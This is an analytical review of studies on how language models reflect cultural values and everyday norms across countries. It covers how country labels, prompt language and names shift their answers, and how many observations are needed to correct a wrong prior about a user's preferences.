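In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) put the World Values Survey's questions to OpenAI's GPT, sampled 1,000 answers to each, and compared them with the answers of 94,278 people in 65 nations. They measured GPT's similarity to each nation by correlating its average answers with people's average answers across the questions. GPT's answers were less similar to people's in nations culturally further from the United States. Across the 49 nations with both figures, the correlation between similarity and cultural distance, measured with an index by Muthukrishna and colleagues, was −0.70.

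GPT's resemblance to a nation correlated even more strongly with that nation's level of human development, at 0.85, so "rich" describes the pattern at least as well as "American" does. When the researchers grouped nations by their answers, GPT was closest to the United States and Uruguay and furthest from countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. GPT was an outlier among the nations on two of the main dimensions of variation.

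Atari and colleagues also gave GPT a task unrelated to values. Given the words "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", some people pair hair with beard because both belong to the same category, and others pair hair with shampoo because people wash hair with shampoo. Pairing by category is more common in WEIRD societies. GPT's choices over 20 such triads were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland.

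*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2024) placed five OpenAI models on a map that political scientists had drawn to compare countries' values. The map uses ten survey questions about topics such as happiness, trust, abortion, national pride and the importance of God. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, finds the two weighted sums of the answers that capture the most variation between countries. One sum runs from traditional to secular values. The other runs from "survival" values, which put economic and physical security first, to "self-expression" values, such as tolerance and environmental protection. These two sums give the position of each country, and of any model that answers the same questions.

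Tao and colleagues asked each model to answer as "an average human being", and for all but the oldest model they averaged over ten variants of that wording. GPT-4o was closest to Finland, at a distance of 0.20, and Andorra, at 0.21, and furthest from Jordan, at 4.10. The paper lists the three nearest countries for GPT-4o and three of its predecessors, and the United States isn't among them for any of the four models.

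They also asked the models to answer as someone born and living in a particular country. For GPT-4o, this reduced the average distance from people's real answers from 2.42 to 1.57. The distance for Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36, but the distance for Finland rose from 0.20 to 2.43. A model's default answers can therefore be closer to those of a country's people than the answers it gives when asked to respond as one of them.

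### How much of this comes from the questionnaire?

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the mapping exercise with 12 models from American, European and Chinese developers, including AceGPT, a Saudi-Chinese model trained for Arabic. They could place only 10 on the map, because AceGPT refused to answer the question about national pride and Meta's Llama 3.1 refused to answer those about homosexuality and abortion. All 10, including four Chinese models, fell in the self-expression half of the map. But their scores on that dimension ranged from 0.88 to 6.05, a wider gap than Tao and colleagues found between GPT-4o and Jordan.

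Nguyen and Ahmad suggest that the shared lean may reflect the training data less than the test, which reduces answers to ten English questions to two dimensions. Their main evidence is that models trained heavily on Chinese text didn't score near China. This is suggestive at best, because Chinese developers also train on a lot of English text. Atari and colleagues found a similar lean using 262 survey variables, so a narrow questionnaire is less of a problem for their study. In both studies, asking the questions in English may have brought out Western answers.

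The exact position of a model is much less reliable than the half of the map it falls in. Nguyen and Ahmad measured how much each model's answer to each question varied when they repeated the question, and how much it varied when they reworded the instructions. They added the two figures and divided the sum by the spread between models' average answers:

noise-to-signal ratio = (variation over repeats + variation over wordings) / variation between models

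The ratio exceeded 1 for 49 of the 117 combinations of model and question that could be scored, or 42 percent. For these combinations, one round of questions can't reliably distinguish a model from the others. But the denominator is the spread among models, not among countries, so the ratio can exceed 1 on a question where models nearly agree, even if their shared answer is far from what most of the world thinks. The result is a good reason not to rank models by culture, but a weaker reason to doubt that they lean the same way.

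Changing the tone of the instructions from neutral to friendly or combative moved one model, Mistral-7B, by 2.4 units on the map. That is about twelve times the distance between GPT-4o and Finland, so which country is nearest to a model doesn't mean much. But Mistral-7B started at 3.66, so the shift didn't move it out of the self-expression half.

Smaller changes, such as to the format of a question, also affect a model's answers. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five models 180 opinion questions that people in 15 countries had answered. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for the number of an option instead of its text. These changes often shifted a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 with answers rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

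Khan and colleagues also re-examined a report that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. When they made the model favour one country's people over another's, it produced a ranking of countries. When they added a neutral option, it chose that option every time. Both results describe real behaviour, but running only one version would have led to a misleading conclusion about the model's values.

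Format affects people's answers as well. A survey that uses one format everywhere can still compare countries, because the format is likely to have a similar effect in each. Using the same format is less helpful for comparing a model with people, since they may react to it differently. It is safer to compare the model's answers when no country is named with its answers to the same questions when the prompt names one.

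A map of values is also a limited guide to everyday conduct. Khan and colleagues grouped countries by one or two dimensions of their values, and the groups matched those based on all six dimensions little better than chance. If values on one dimension predict so little about values on another, a model's position between Finland and Andorra is poor evidence of what it will write about everyday customs, such as those about shoes.

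### Models' estimates of norms in 90 societies

The survey of 150 everyday scenarios in 90 societies made it possible to test models directly on everyday norms. Eriksson and colleagues gave language models a society and a scenario, such as arguing at a party, and asked for the average rating that people there would give. They tested GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and averaged five answers for each combination.

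All four models made societies look too similar, a tendency called compression. Their estimates varied across societies less than half as much as the surveyed averages did, with a ratio of standard deviations between 0.43 and 0.49. Random error in the survey exaggerates the real differences somewhat, and correcting for it raises the ratio to between 0.47 and 0.54. Compression persisted when the researchers asked more directly how appropriate the behaviour was, and when they replaced the original scale with one from 0 to 100. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) reports the same tendency for broad values, with models placing all countries close together near the middle of most dimensions.

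The models were also poor at judging which societies are stricter about a given behaviour. For each scenario, Eriksson and colleagues correlated each model's estimates with the survey averages across societies. The mean correlation ranged from 0.23 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.33 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Correcting for random error in both the survey and the models' answers raised this range only to 0.26–0.40.

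Stretching a model's compressed estimates to match the survey's spread would make them less accurate. Suppose that predicting the worldwide average for every society gives an average squared error of 1. If a model gets the worldwide average right, spreads societies *c* times as widely as the survey does, and has a correlation of *r* with the survey, its average squared error is 1 + *c*² − 2*cr*. With Gemini 3.1 Pro's average figures, this is about 0.91, which makes the typical error about 5 percent smaller than predicting the worldwide average would. With Claude Opus 4.6's figures, it is about 1.00, which is no improvement. Stretching the estimates to full size, so that *c* is 1, would raise the squared error to at least 1.34.

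The error is smallest when *c* equals *r*, so models with correlations of around 0.3 would be more accurate if their estimates varied even less between societies. These models understate how much societies differ, but they are still overconfident about which way each society differs.

This calculation uses average figures, but the correlations vary widely between behaviours. GPT-5's correlation with the survey was 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. For kissing, the same formula implies that GPT-5's information about the country cuts the typical error by about a fifth. In all four models, the correlations were higher for behaviours that survey participants called vulgar. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more explicitly about cultural differences over such behaviour. Travel guides, for example, warn visitors about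 kissing in public but have little reason to mention newspapers. This explanation is provisional because the survey covered only 15 behaviours.

The large share of students in the survey's sample probably does not explain the low correlation. When the researchers asked GPT-5 about university students specifically, its answers correlated with the students' own ratings at 0.30, barely higher than the 0.28 for the general question.

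The models had other faults that have little to do with culture. On average, they rated behaviour 0.19 to 0.64 points less acceptable than people did, and they exaggerated the contrast between acceptable and unacceptable scenarios. Their average error was between 0.68 and 0.93 points on the survey's scale from −2.5 to +2.5, while a society's average typically differs from the common mean by half a point. Much of a model's error about one society's norms would also appear in its ratings for most other societies.

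### Asking in the local language

The main test used English, but people had answered the survey in their own languages, so Eriksson and colleagues repeated part of the test in local languages for 16 societies and 30 scenarios. The average error fell by only 0.02 to 0.11 points, and the correlations with the survey rose by 0.04 to 0.12.

Asking in local languages reduced the compression of differences between societies more than it reduced the errors. Claude Opus 4.6's answers for the 16 societies varied 41 percent as widely as the survey's when it was asked in English and 82 percent as widely in local languages, but its average error fell by only 0.02 points. In a further test, the researchers asked four models about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in each of the four countries' languages. Compared with asking in English, using each country's own language added variation that matched the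 surveyed differences better in two models but not in the other two.

Algeria and Saudi Arabia provide a cleaner comparison, because people in both countries answered the same Arabic questionnaire. None of the models reproduced the differences the survey found between the two countries, in English or in Arabic. Changing the language can evidently make a model's answers more varied without making them more accurate.

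### Are the estimates worse for poorer societies?

Models made smaller errors for more developed societies. Eriksson and colleagues removed each model's general tendency to rate a society too harshly or too leniently, then correlated its remaining error with the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy. Across 85 societies, the correlations ranged from −0.52 to −0.77.

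Models may make these errors because they have read less about poorer countries, but two features of the survey data also predict the errors. Less developed societies tended to have more unusual patterns of norms, which are harder to guess from a typical pattern. Their average ratings also varied less between scenarios, which makes models less accurate because they exaggerate such differences.

Most of the gradient disappeared once the researchers accounted for both features. The standardised effect, which equals the correlation before this adjustment, shrank from −0.75 to −0.14 for GPT-5 and from −0.77 to −0.17 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It was close to zero for Claude Opus 4.6 and changed sign for GPT-5.4, though neither result was distinguishable from no effect.

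This doesn't rule out a gap in the models' knowledge. Development and the variation between scenarios are correlated at 0.71, so the analysis can't fully separate their effects, and adjusting for one may remove part of a real effect of the other. The survey may also have contributed to the gradient. Careless answers pull averages towards the middle of the scale and make scenarios look more alike, and the share of participants who passed the attention check varied widely between societies. Whatever the cause, a developer who relies on these estimates should expect them to match local ratings less closely in poorer countries.

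### In what sense is the default American?

Eriksson and colleagues also asked each model to rate the 150 scenarios without naming a society, then compared these default ratings with the model's own estimates for each of the 90 societies. The United States was the closest match for GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, at an average distance of 0.11 to 0.20 points. For Claude Opus 4.6, Australia was closest at 0.16 and the United States second at 0.17. Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom were also among the closest matches.

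These distances are small partly because compression pushes all of a model's estimates together. Even the average of its estimates for all 90 societies was only 0.19 to 0.30 points from the default. But the United States didn't come out closest merely by being typical, since it ranked between 40th and 81st in closeness to the average of the model's other estimates.

In an earlier experiment with a similar result, *Is It Bad to Work All the Time?* (Liu, Samir and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-4o rate rules of thumb drawn from film plots, such as whether it is commendable to marry within one's own religion. The model gave ratings first with no background specified, and then as someone from the United States, Iran, India or China. The default ratings were closest to the American ones, at a distance of 0.12 on a measure where zero means that two sets of ratings match. The distances were 0.20 for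 Iran, 0.24 for India and 0.33 for China. Because the experiment included only these four countries, it couldn't show whether the default was closer to another, such as Australia.

Both tests compare a model with itself, which largely avoids the problems with question format. They show that adding "in the United States" to a question changes the answer less than naming most other countries does.

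The result was different when Eriksson and colleagues compared the default with the ratings people had given in the survey. Depending on the model, the United States ranked between 4th and 24th of the 90 societies in closeness to the default. This comparison is less secure because the survey's American sample wasn't representative, and a model's general harshness can bring it closer to a strict society for reasons unrelated to culture. Still, it doesn't support the idea that the default matches American norms especially well.

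"American default" can therefore mean that a model answers as it would if told that the user is American, or that its answers match what Americans themselves consider appropriate. There is good evidence for the first claim and much weaker evidence for the second. A model can fit the first description without fitting the second because what it has learned about Americans is partly wrong.

A model's default can match its estimate of a country's norms without matching the norms themselves. Suppose a model assumes, unless told otherwise, that people keep their shoes on at home, and also estimates that nearly all Americans do so. Its default would match its estimate for America but would be wrong for most Americans, who say they take their shoes off at home. A developer who heard that the model had an American default might focus on correcting it for users in Turkey and leave it unchanged for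 Americans, even though the assumption is wrong in both countries.

It is also unclear whether a model has learned an idea of American life that it applies when nobody names a country, or a generic set of answers, mostly from English text. Naming the United States may barely change generic answers because so much of that text has an American setting without mentioning it. Liu and colleagues offer some support for a generic default. People from the four countries judged GPT-4o's rules of thumb to be about as accurate as human-written ones, but slightly less specific to any culture.

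### Why models still do well on American norms

Models are good at predicting what Americans on average consider appropriate. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* compares models' predictions with 555 Americans' ratings of everyday scenarios on a scale from 0 to 9. The researchers measured how far each participant's ratings and each model's predictions were from the group averages. GPT-4.5 was closer to these averages than every participant. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 were each closer than at least 96 percent of participants, even when the researchers rounded the models' predictions to whole numbers to match the participants' scale.

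The participants, however, gave their own opinions, while the models predicted the average opinion. Someone who thinks singing on a bus is fine therefore counts as inaccurate if most people disagree. *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* (2026) describes a fairer comparison, in which 320 people also had to estimate the average. Six models still clearly outperformed the average person.

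A model can achieve much of this success without information specific to America. If it has learned the order in which people everywhere rank everyday behaviours, it can predict most of the variation between scenarios in any country. In the 90-society test, the models' estimates correlated with the survey at 0.83 to 0.87 across scenarios within a society, but at only 0.23 to 0.33 across societies. A model can therefore predict that Americans mind shouting at a funeral more than talking in a park without being able to predict how Americans differ from Canadians.

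Models also had less of an advantage over individuals in the 90-society survey. Averaged across societies, Claude Opus 4.6 was closer to the local average than 82 percent of respondents, and the other three models were closer than 46 to 58 percent. In individual societies the figure ranged from 2 to 99 percent. GPT-5's average error was 9 percent of the scale's length in the American study and about 17 percent across the 90 societies. It was still 16 percent across the survey's Western societies alone, so the gap between the two studies probably comes more from differences in their samples, scenarios and scales than from the countries the second study added.

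The remaining errors in the American study suggest how models get American norms wrong. All four models rated kissing at the movies as more acceptable than Americans did, with estimates between 6.1 and 7.5 against an actual average of 4.6. The researchers suspect that the models absorbed this from films and fiction, which show the couple's romance but not the irritation of the people behind them. GPT-4.5 rated reading in church at 2.7, while Americans gave it 6.4, perhaps because the Americans were thinking of hymns and scripture.

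Different models also tend to err in the same direction, so averaging their estimates helps little. A developer who checks one model's assumptions about American manners against another's may find that both make the same mistake. Individual people guess much less accurately than models, but their errors differ enough that averaging their guesses helps a great deal. Combining people's guesses with models' estimates gives better results than using either alone.

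## How far does a country label, a language or a name move the default?

Before an assistant has any history with a new user, it usually has a few clues, such as the language of the first message, a name, or a country listed on the account. Using these clues is the first and coarsest step of personalization, because they place the user in a group without showing what that user prefers. They change the assistant's prior, and whether they improve it depends on what the model has learned about the group.

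### Advice on personal dilemmas in ten countries

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on ten personal dilemmas. In one, an eldest child has a career opportunity abroad while ageing parents need regular support at home. In others, a family presses for an arranged marriage, or an employee is certain that a manager has made a mistake. The audit covered ten countries and separately varied the prompt's language (English or a main language of the country) and whether the prompt included a sentence such as "I am from India". Two other language models scored the 840 answers from 1 (strongly collectivist, putting family and community first) to 5 (strongly individualist).

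On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the audit's estimates of local values, which were based on the World Values Survey. The gap was widest for Nigeria, at 1.85 points, and the paper's tables imply gaps of about 1.2 for Russia and China. The advice leaned most toward individualism on marriage and women's careers. Japan was the only country whose users got more group-minded advice than the survey figures implied, with a gap of −0.43. Jeripity Venkata concludes that the models had learned an outdated picture of Japan.

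English advice with no country named scored 4.23. Naming Germany raised the score to 4.40, while naming Nigeria lowered it to 3.78, China, Japan or Mexico to 3.50, and India to 3.05. India's label moved the score more than twice as far as Nigeria's, although the two countries' values are close in the audit's estimates. Naming Japan moved the advice further from the audit's estimate for Japan, from about 0.1 points above it to about 0.6 points below.

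The estimates of local values look doubtful, though. In them, Indians are slightly more accepting of divorce than Germans or Americans. The likely reason is a mix-up of survey questions. The paper lists question 45 as the one on divorce and question 71 as the one on authority, but in the survey's questionnaire, question 45 is about respect for authority and question 71 is about confidence in the government. Japan also has the highest possible estimate, 5.00, for both "divorce" and religion, so on the four dilemmas that use those estimates, advice to Japanese users could only match the estimate or seem too traditional. The Japanese result is a plausible case of a stereotype, but it needs a better test.

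The finding that labels shift advice by very different amounts depends on the two scoring models, though not on the estimates. Both models were given the user's supposed country, which may have influenced their scores. In the one case that allows a check, the effect was small. English advice with no country in the prompt scored 4.17 when the scoring models were told the user was Nigerian and 4.23 when they were told the user was American.

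### Moving towards a country without matching it

A country label can shift a model's answers in the right direction and still leave them far from correct. *Calibrated to Whom?* (Asseri and Asseri, 2026) measured the direction of the shift and the remaining error separately for JEV, a model that TypeSafe AI released in September 2026. JEV returns a probability for each possible answer to a question instead of writing text. It answered 24 questions from the Values Survey Module, a questionnaire that scores six dimensions devised by the social psychologist Geert Hofstede, such as individualism and long-term orientation. JEV answered as 12 Saudi personas, as 12 American personas of the same ages and genders, and with no persona.

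Asseri and Asseri treated each set of six scores as the coordinates of a point. They drew a line from the average of the American personas, at position 0, to the average of the Saudi personas, at position 1, and found the place on the line nearest to the default. It was close to the American end, at 0.08 in English and 0.06 in Arabic, but this position does not measure how far the default is from the line. In English, the line was 100 points long and the default was 61 points away from it. The default was therefore 62 points from the American average and 111 from the Saudi average, so it was closer to the American personas but did not closely resemble them.

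The researchers then compared the change from American to Saudi personas with the difference between Hofstede's published scores for the two countries. In English, JEV's answers covered 87 percent of the expected difference, but the remaining discrepancy was 62 percent as large as that difference because the answers also shifted in other directions. Similarly, a hiker who should walk 100 metres north but ends up 87 metres north and 61 metres east is 13 metres short and 61 metres off to the side, which is √(13² + 61²), or about 62 metres, from the destination. By this measure, naming the nationality removed 38 percent of the error.

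Much of the sideways error came from long-term orientation. Hofstede's score is 10 points higher for Saudi Arabia than for the United States, but JEV's Saudi personas scored 33 points lower than its American ones. JEV also exaggerated the gap in indulgence, which was 43 points instead of 16. In Arabic, the answers covered only 62 percent of the expected difference, but the sideways error also shrank, so the discrepancy was about the same, at 60 percent. Hofstede's scores are a rough benchmark because they come from different periods and unmatched samples. But with any benchmark, a test that measures only how far a label moves a model towards a country can make the label look much more accurate than it is.

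Personas showed less of the expected difference between nationalities when they included age and gender as well as nationality. The share fell from 96 to 85 percent in English and from 81 to 57 percent in Arabic. Older Saudi personas scored 58 points lower on individualism than young ones, a gap about as large as the one between Saudis and Americans. A developer who adds an age field to a user's profile may therefore add stereotypes about age to those about nationality.

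### Naming the country or using its language

Many services know which language a user writes in but not where they live. Language alone changes what models write. MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn't culturally neutral, research finds* describes a study in which OpenAI's GPT and Baidu's ERNIE answered differently depending on the language of the prompt, and English prompts produced answers with a more independent outlook. But this shift is useful for personalization only if it brings the answers closer to those of the language's speakers.

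Luther and Brown (2025), in *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, compared the effect of changing the prompt's language with that of naming a country. They gave Hofstede's questionnaire to two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and four from OpenAI, and measured how far the answers were from the published scores for China and the United States. Switching the prompt from English to Chinese brought the six models' answers 15 percent closer to China's scores. Naming China in an English prompt brought them 30 percent closer, but naming it in a Chinese prompt brought them only about 22 percent closer.

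The average hides large differences between models. GPT-4.1 came within about 15 points per dimension of China's scores when it simply answered in Chinese. Both DeepSeek models stayed closer to the American scores under every combination of language and label, so a Chinese developer doesn't guarantee a Chinese default. However, as Asseri and Asseri point out, researchers who use this questionnaire must choose a constant to add to each dimension's score, and the choice affects which country a model seems to be near.

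*LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025), a larger study, avoided much of this problem by correlating models' answers with people's. It tested ten models on 63 survey questions in 11 languages and again found that naming the culture improved the match more than using its language. Doing both was no better than naming the culture in English. With either cue, the models still leaned towards the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan.

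Language cues can push models in opposite directions, which is one reason to prefer an explicit label. In Jeripity Venkata's audit, with the country already named, switching to the local language made Claude's advice 0.14 points more collectivist and Gemini's 0.14 points more individualist. GPT-5.4 showed no reliable difference. These shifts are small, like the gains from local languages in the survey of everyday norms. Language is also an ambiguous clue about place, since someone writing in Arabic could be in Morocco or Saudi Arabia, and someone writing in English could be almost anywhere.

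Developers sometimes instruct a model to answer in English as a native speaker of another language, to get the effect of that language without using it. In *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, Won and Hu (2026) tested this approach on 600 questions from a public forum about interpersonal problems. Eight models answered the questions in 12 languages other than English, and the researchers translated the answers into English. The same models also answered in English as "native speakers" of each language.

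One question concerned a boyfriend who answered all criticism with "I didn't mean to". In Korean, GPT-5.5 suggested telling him that the feedback was meant to improve the relationship and wasn't an attack. When it answered in English as a native Korean speaker, it suggested telling him to stop defending himself and take responsibility. Across all questions, persona answers used warmer words than answers in the language itself, but gave less concrete advice and paid less attention to the other person's feelings. They also favoured confrontation more when the models had to pick a course of action. The results show that a persona is a poor substitute for the language itself, but not that advice in Korean is closer to what Koreans would advise, because Won and Hu didn't ask speakers which version they preferred.

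### What a name suggests

A model can infer a user's culture from their name even if they never state a nationality. *Presumed Cultural Identity* (Pawar, Arora and colleagues, 2025) gave models 900 names from 30 cultures and asked for everyday suggestions. The models often tailored their suggestions to the culture they associated with the name, especially when asked about clothing. When several countries shared a name, the models tended to link it to one dominant country. Someone called Maria might live in Manila, Lisbon or Chicago, so a model that assumes one of these places will give some Marias advice meant for another.

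Pawar and colleagues note that a name can reach the model because the chatbot asked for it, because it appears in a CV, or because a memory feature stored it. Users don't necessarily give their names as a cultural clue, and someone who asks for help with a CV may not expect the name on it to influence later suggestions about what to wear.

Other experiments found that the choice of cue can matter more than the group it indicates. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) used a first name, an explicit label, earlier conversations or dialect to signal that an American user was Black or white. They sent three models 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice, including variants that signalled gender, and recorded how each cue changed the answers.

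The same type of cue changed the answers for both racial groups in patterns that correlated at about 0.98. Different cues for the same group produced patterns that correlated at only about 0.66. For names, the correlation between the groups was about 0.99, so adding a name changed the answers in much the same way whichever group it suggested.

The tasks differed from those of Pawar and colleagues, which may explain why the findings seem to conflict. Tonneau and colleagues deliberately chose questions whose right answer doesn't depend on race, such as whether to see a doctor about unexplained weight loss. A request for clothing suggestions leaves much more room for assumptions about culture. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, by Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, compared six cues in seven models on writing and advice tasks. The cues' effects were highly correlated overall but differed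 enough to change conclusions about bias. A developer who has tested an assistant with country labels therefore can't assume that it will respond to names the same way.

### Does the model know the custom once the country is named?

Even a correct label is of little use if the model doesn't know what people in that country do. Online sources such as Wikipedia often leave out such knowledge, so *BLEnD* (2024) tests it with questions about everyday life in 16 countries and regions and 13 languages. In *SemEval-2026 Task 7*, Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues (2026) extended the test to 33 combinations of language and place and ran a public competition on it. The questions name the place and ask, for instance, when people there typically have dinner or what snack is most common among schoolchildren. Local people provided the correct answers without using search engines or language models.

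On the new material, GPT-4.1 did best on questions in English about Singapore, with 85.2 percent of its short answers correct. It did worst on questions in Arabic about Morocco, with 31.2 percent. For most places in the new material, the researchers asked in both the local language and English:

| Place and local language | GPT-4.1, local language (%) | GPT-4.1, English (%) |
|---|---|---|
| France, French | 78.6 | 67.4 |
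| Japan, Japanese | 66.4 | 54.0 |
| Ireland, Irish | 41.0 | 60.0 |
| Sri Lanka, Tamil | 38.6 | 47.4 |
| Morocco, Arabic | 31.2 | 43.4 |

Using the local language helped where GPT-4.1 had probably been trained on a lot of text in it, as with French and Japanese, and hurt where it had probably been trained on less. Part of the gap between languages may come from the scoring, which required an answer to match a local person's wording almost exactly. When one team had people check its system's answers about Iran, they scored them 18 percentage points higher than the automatic scoring did. The gap remained in the top-ranked short-answer entry, which combined the newer GPT-5.2 with a search of cultural documents. It averaged 59.5 percent, the same as GPT-4.1 alone, but scored only 32 percent in Moroccan Arabic.

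Models scored much higher when they could choose from four answers, each from a different country or region. GPT-4.1 averaged 93 percent, and even for Morocco it scored 85 percent. It could recognise many customs that it didn't produce unprompted. An assistant writing a note to guests has the harder task, because it has no list of customs to choose from.

### When a label helps

Naming the country helps most when the default is wrong for most people there and the model can predict what they do instead. In the earlier example, 90 percent of a country's hosts ask guests to take their shoes off. If an assistant leaves out the shoe line by default but adds it when told the country, the share of wrong notes falls from 90 to 10 percent. The model doesn't have to predict anything else about the country, and its estimate of how common the custom is can be rough as long as the assistant still adds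 the line.

The same change does harm if the model's information about the country is out of date. Suppose only 30 percent of hosts in another country still ask for shoes off, but the model learned from old travel guides that describe the custom as universal. Adding the country label then raises the share of hosts the assistant is wrong about from 30 percent to 70 percent. *LLMs and Cultural Values* records more obvious stereotypes. When the prompt asked for a Dutch person's ideal job, Gemini described leading bicycle tours past windmills, tulip fields and cheese factories. Llama began several of its answers as a Russian with "Comrade". A user would probably laugh at these, but might not notice a stereotype in sensible-sounding advice about a manager or a marriage.

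Names add another risk because the model must first guess the country or culture from them. Suppose that 40 percent of users with a certain name follow the customs of a country where 90 percent of hosts ask guests to take off their shoes, and that the other 60 percent behave like American hosts, of whom 24 percent ask. About half of all users with that name would then want the line about shoes, so the name is almost useless for deciding whether to include it. An assistant that always included the line for that name would be wrong for about half of these users, most of them from the group that behaves like American hosts.

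Information about a person's values can replace some of this guesswork. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) turned real survey respondents' answers about matters such as religion and authority into short descriptions of their values. Models then used these descriptions to predict how people in ten countries had answered other questions in the same survey. The predicted national averages were usually more accurate than those the models produced from a country label. The largest gains were in countries that training text probably covers poorly, such as Ghana. Adding nationality to the descriptions made little further difference.

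The country label also produced simulated populations whose members agreed with each other far more than real people do. Describing individual values restored only some of the missing variety. The researchers scored only national averages, so it is less clear how well such a description would predict one person's answers, or whether it would predict anything about shoes.

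## How many observations does it take to correct a wrong prior?

An assistant uses a country label, a language or a name to make a starting guess about a user, and only evidence from the user can then correct it. The number of observations this takes depends on how wrong the guess was, how much weight the assistant gives it, and how clear the user's signals are. The calculation below relates these factors for a learner that weighs its evidence correctly, and real assistants may do worse.

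### The updating formula

Suppose an assistant has to learn how bluntly a user likes to hear about mistakes in their writing. Let *θ* be the user's true preference, with higher numbers meaning blunter. Before seeing any evidence about the user, the assistant assumes that preferences follow a bell curve with mean *m* and variance *τ*². Each observation, such as the user's reaction to a comment, equals *θ* plus random noise with variance *σ*², which covers everything else that affects the reaction, including the user's mood that day.

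The best estimate weights each source of information by one over its variance. The prior therefore gets a weight of 1/*τ*², and the average of *n* observations, *x̄*, gets a weight of *n*/*σ*². Multiplying both weights by *σ*² turns them into *k* and *n*, where *k* = *σ*²/*τ*²:

estimate = (*k* × *m* + *n* × *x̄*) / (*k* + *n*)

The prior counts for as much as *k* observations, so *k* is called the prior strength. *Predictively Consistent Prior Effective Sample Sizes* (Neuenschwander, Weber and colleagues, 2019) describes how designers of clinical trials use the same quantity to decide how far results from earlier patients can replace results from new ones.

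Let *d* be the initial gap between *m* and *θ*. The noise averages out to zero, so the average gap after *n* observations is

remaining gap = *d* × *k* / (*k* + *n*)

If *k* is 4, half the gap remains after 4 observations, a quarter after 12 and a tenth after 36. Each halving takes twice as many new observations as the one before.

The same fractions apply to yes-or-no preferences. Suppose an assistant starts with a 25 percent estimate, with a strength of 4, that a user wants a work email to open with a question about the recipient's family. If the user always wants the question, the estimate rises to 62.5 percent after 4 emails, 81 percent after 12 and 92.5 percent after 36.

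To bring the average gap down to a tolerance *e*, the assistant needs *k* × (*d*/*e* − 1) observations. With *k* = 4 and *e* = 0.25, it needs 4 observations for a user who starts 0.5 away and 28 for a user who starts 2 away, so in this case quadrupling the starting distance multiplies the number of observations by seven.

These figures describe the average gap, and noise adds further error. If *σ*² is 4, noise typically shifts the estimate by 0.5 after 4 observations and by 0.33 after 28. Noise can shift the estimate in either direction, but the gap left by the prior is always on the same side, so a user who prefers gentle comments will keep getting comments that are, on average, too blunt.

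### The cost of starting further away

The average squared error of the estimate has two parts:

squared error = (*k* × *d* / (*k* + *n*))² + *n* × *σ*² / (*k* + *n*)²

Only the first part, which comes from bias, depends on where the user started, and it grows with *d*². When *k* is 4, its total from before the first observation onwards is about 4.5 × *d*². That is about 1.1 for the user who starts 0.5 away and 18 for the user who starts 2 away, which is sixteen times as much.

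A wrong prior can still be better than none. Without a prior, an assistant would use the average of its observations, which has a squared error of *σ*²/*n*. The prior reduces this error whenever *d*² is less than 2*τ*² + *σ*²/*n*. With *τ*² = 1, it helps users within about 1.4 of its centre, however many observations the assistant has. If the bell curve is right, that is 84 percent of users.

For the other 16 percent, the prior eventually makes the estimates worse. With *σ*² = 4, from the third observation onwards, an assistant without a prior would give better estimates for someone who starts 2 away. A developer who looks only at average performance would see a clear benefit from the prior and could miss this group.

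### What is it worth to know the user's society?

The same arithmetic can express the value of a country label in observations. Suppose that preferences vary around the world with a total variance of 1, that *σ*² is 4, and that the prior is centred on the world average. Let *s* be the share of the variance that lies between societies. Knowing the average in the user's society reduces the uncertainty about the user from 1 to 1 − *s*. Observing the user *n* times reduces it to *k*/(*k* + *n*). These are equal when

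*n* = *k* × *s* / (1 − *s*)

Knowing the society is worth about 0.4 of an observation if societies account for 10 percent of the variance, and 4 observations if they account for 50 percent. At the 7 to 20 percent estimated earlier for everyday norms, it is worth between 0.3 and 1 observation.

The value also depends on how noisy the observations are:

| Share of variance between societies | Clear observations (*σ*² = 1) | Moderately noisy (*σ*² = 4) | Very noisy (*σ*² = 16) |
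|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| 20% | 0.25 | 1 | 4 |
| 50% | 1 | 4 | 16 |

An assistant that can ask a question and get a clear answer therefore gains little from the country label. The label is more useful to a system that has to rely on weak signals, such as how long someone looks at a suggestion.

These figures assume that the assistant has the society's exact average, but language models have only rough estimates. The correlations of around 0.3 in the 90-society test imply that these estimates capture only about 9 percent of the variance between societies. If that variance is 10 percent of the total, the label is worth about 0.04 of an observation, even if the assistant uses it optimally. For customs such as removing shoes, the label can be worth far more.

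### Users far from the average

Knowing a person's society is worth 0.4 of an observation on average across all societies and their members. It adds nothing in a society whose average matches the world's, because the prior already has the right centre. If 10 percent of the variance lies between societies, a society two standard deviations from the world average is 0.63 away from it, and a prior that ignores the society is off by that amount in the same direction for the society as a whole. Knowing the society is then worth about 1.4 observations on average for its members, more than three times the overall figure.

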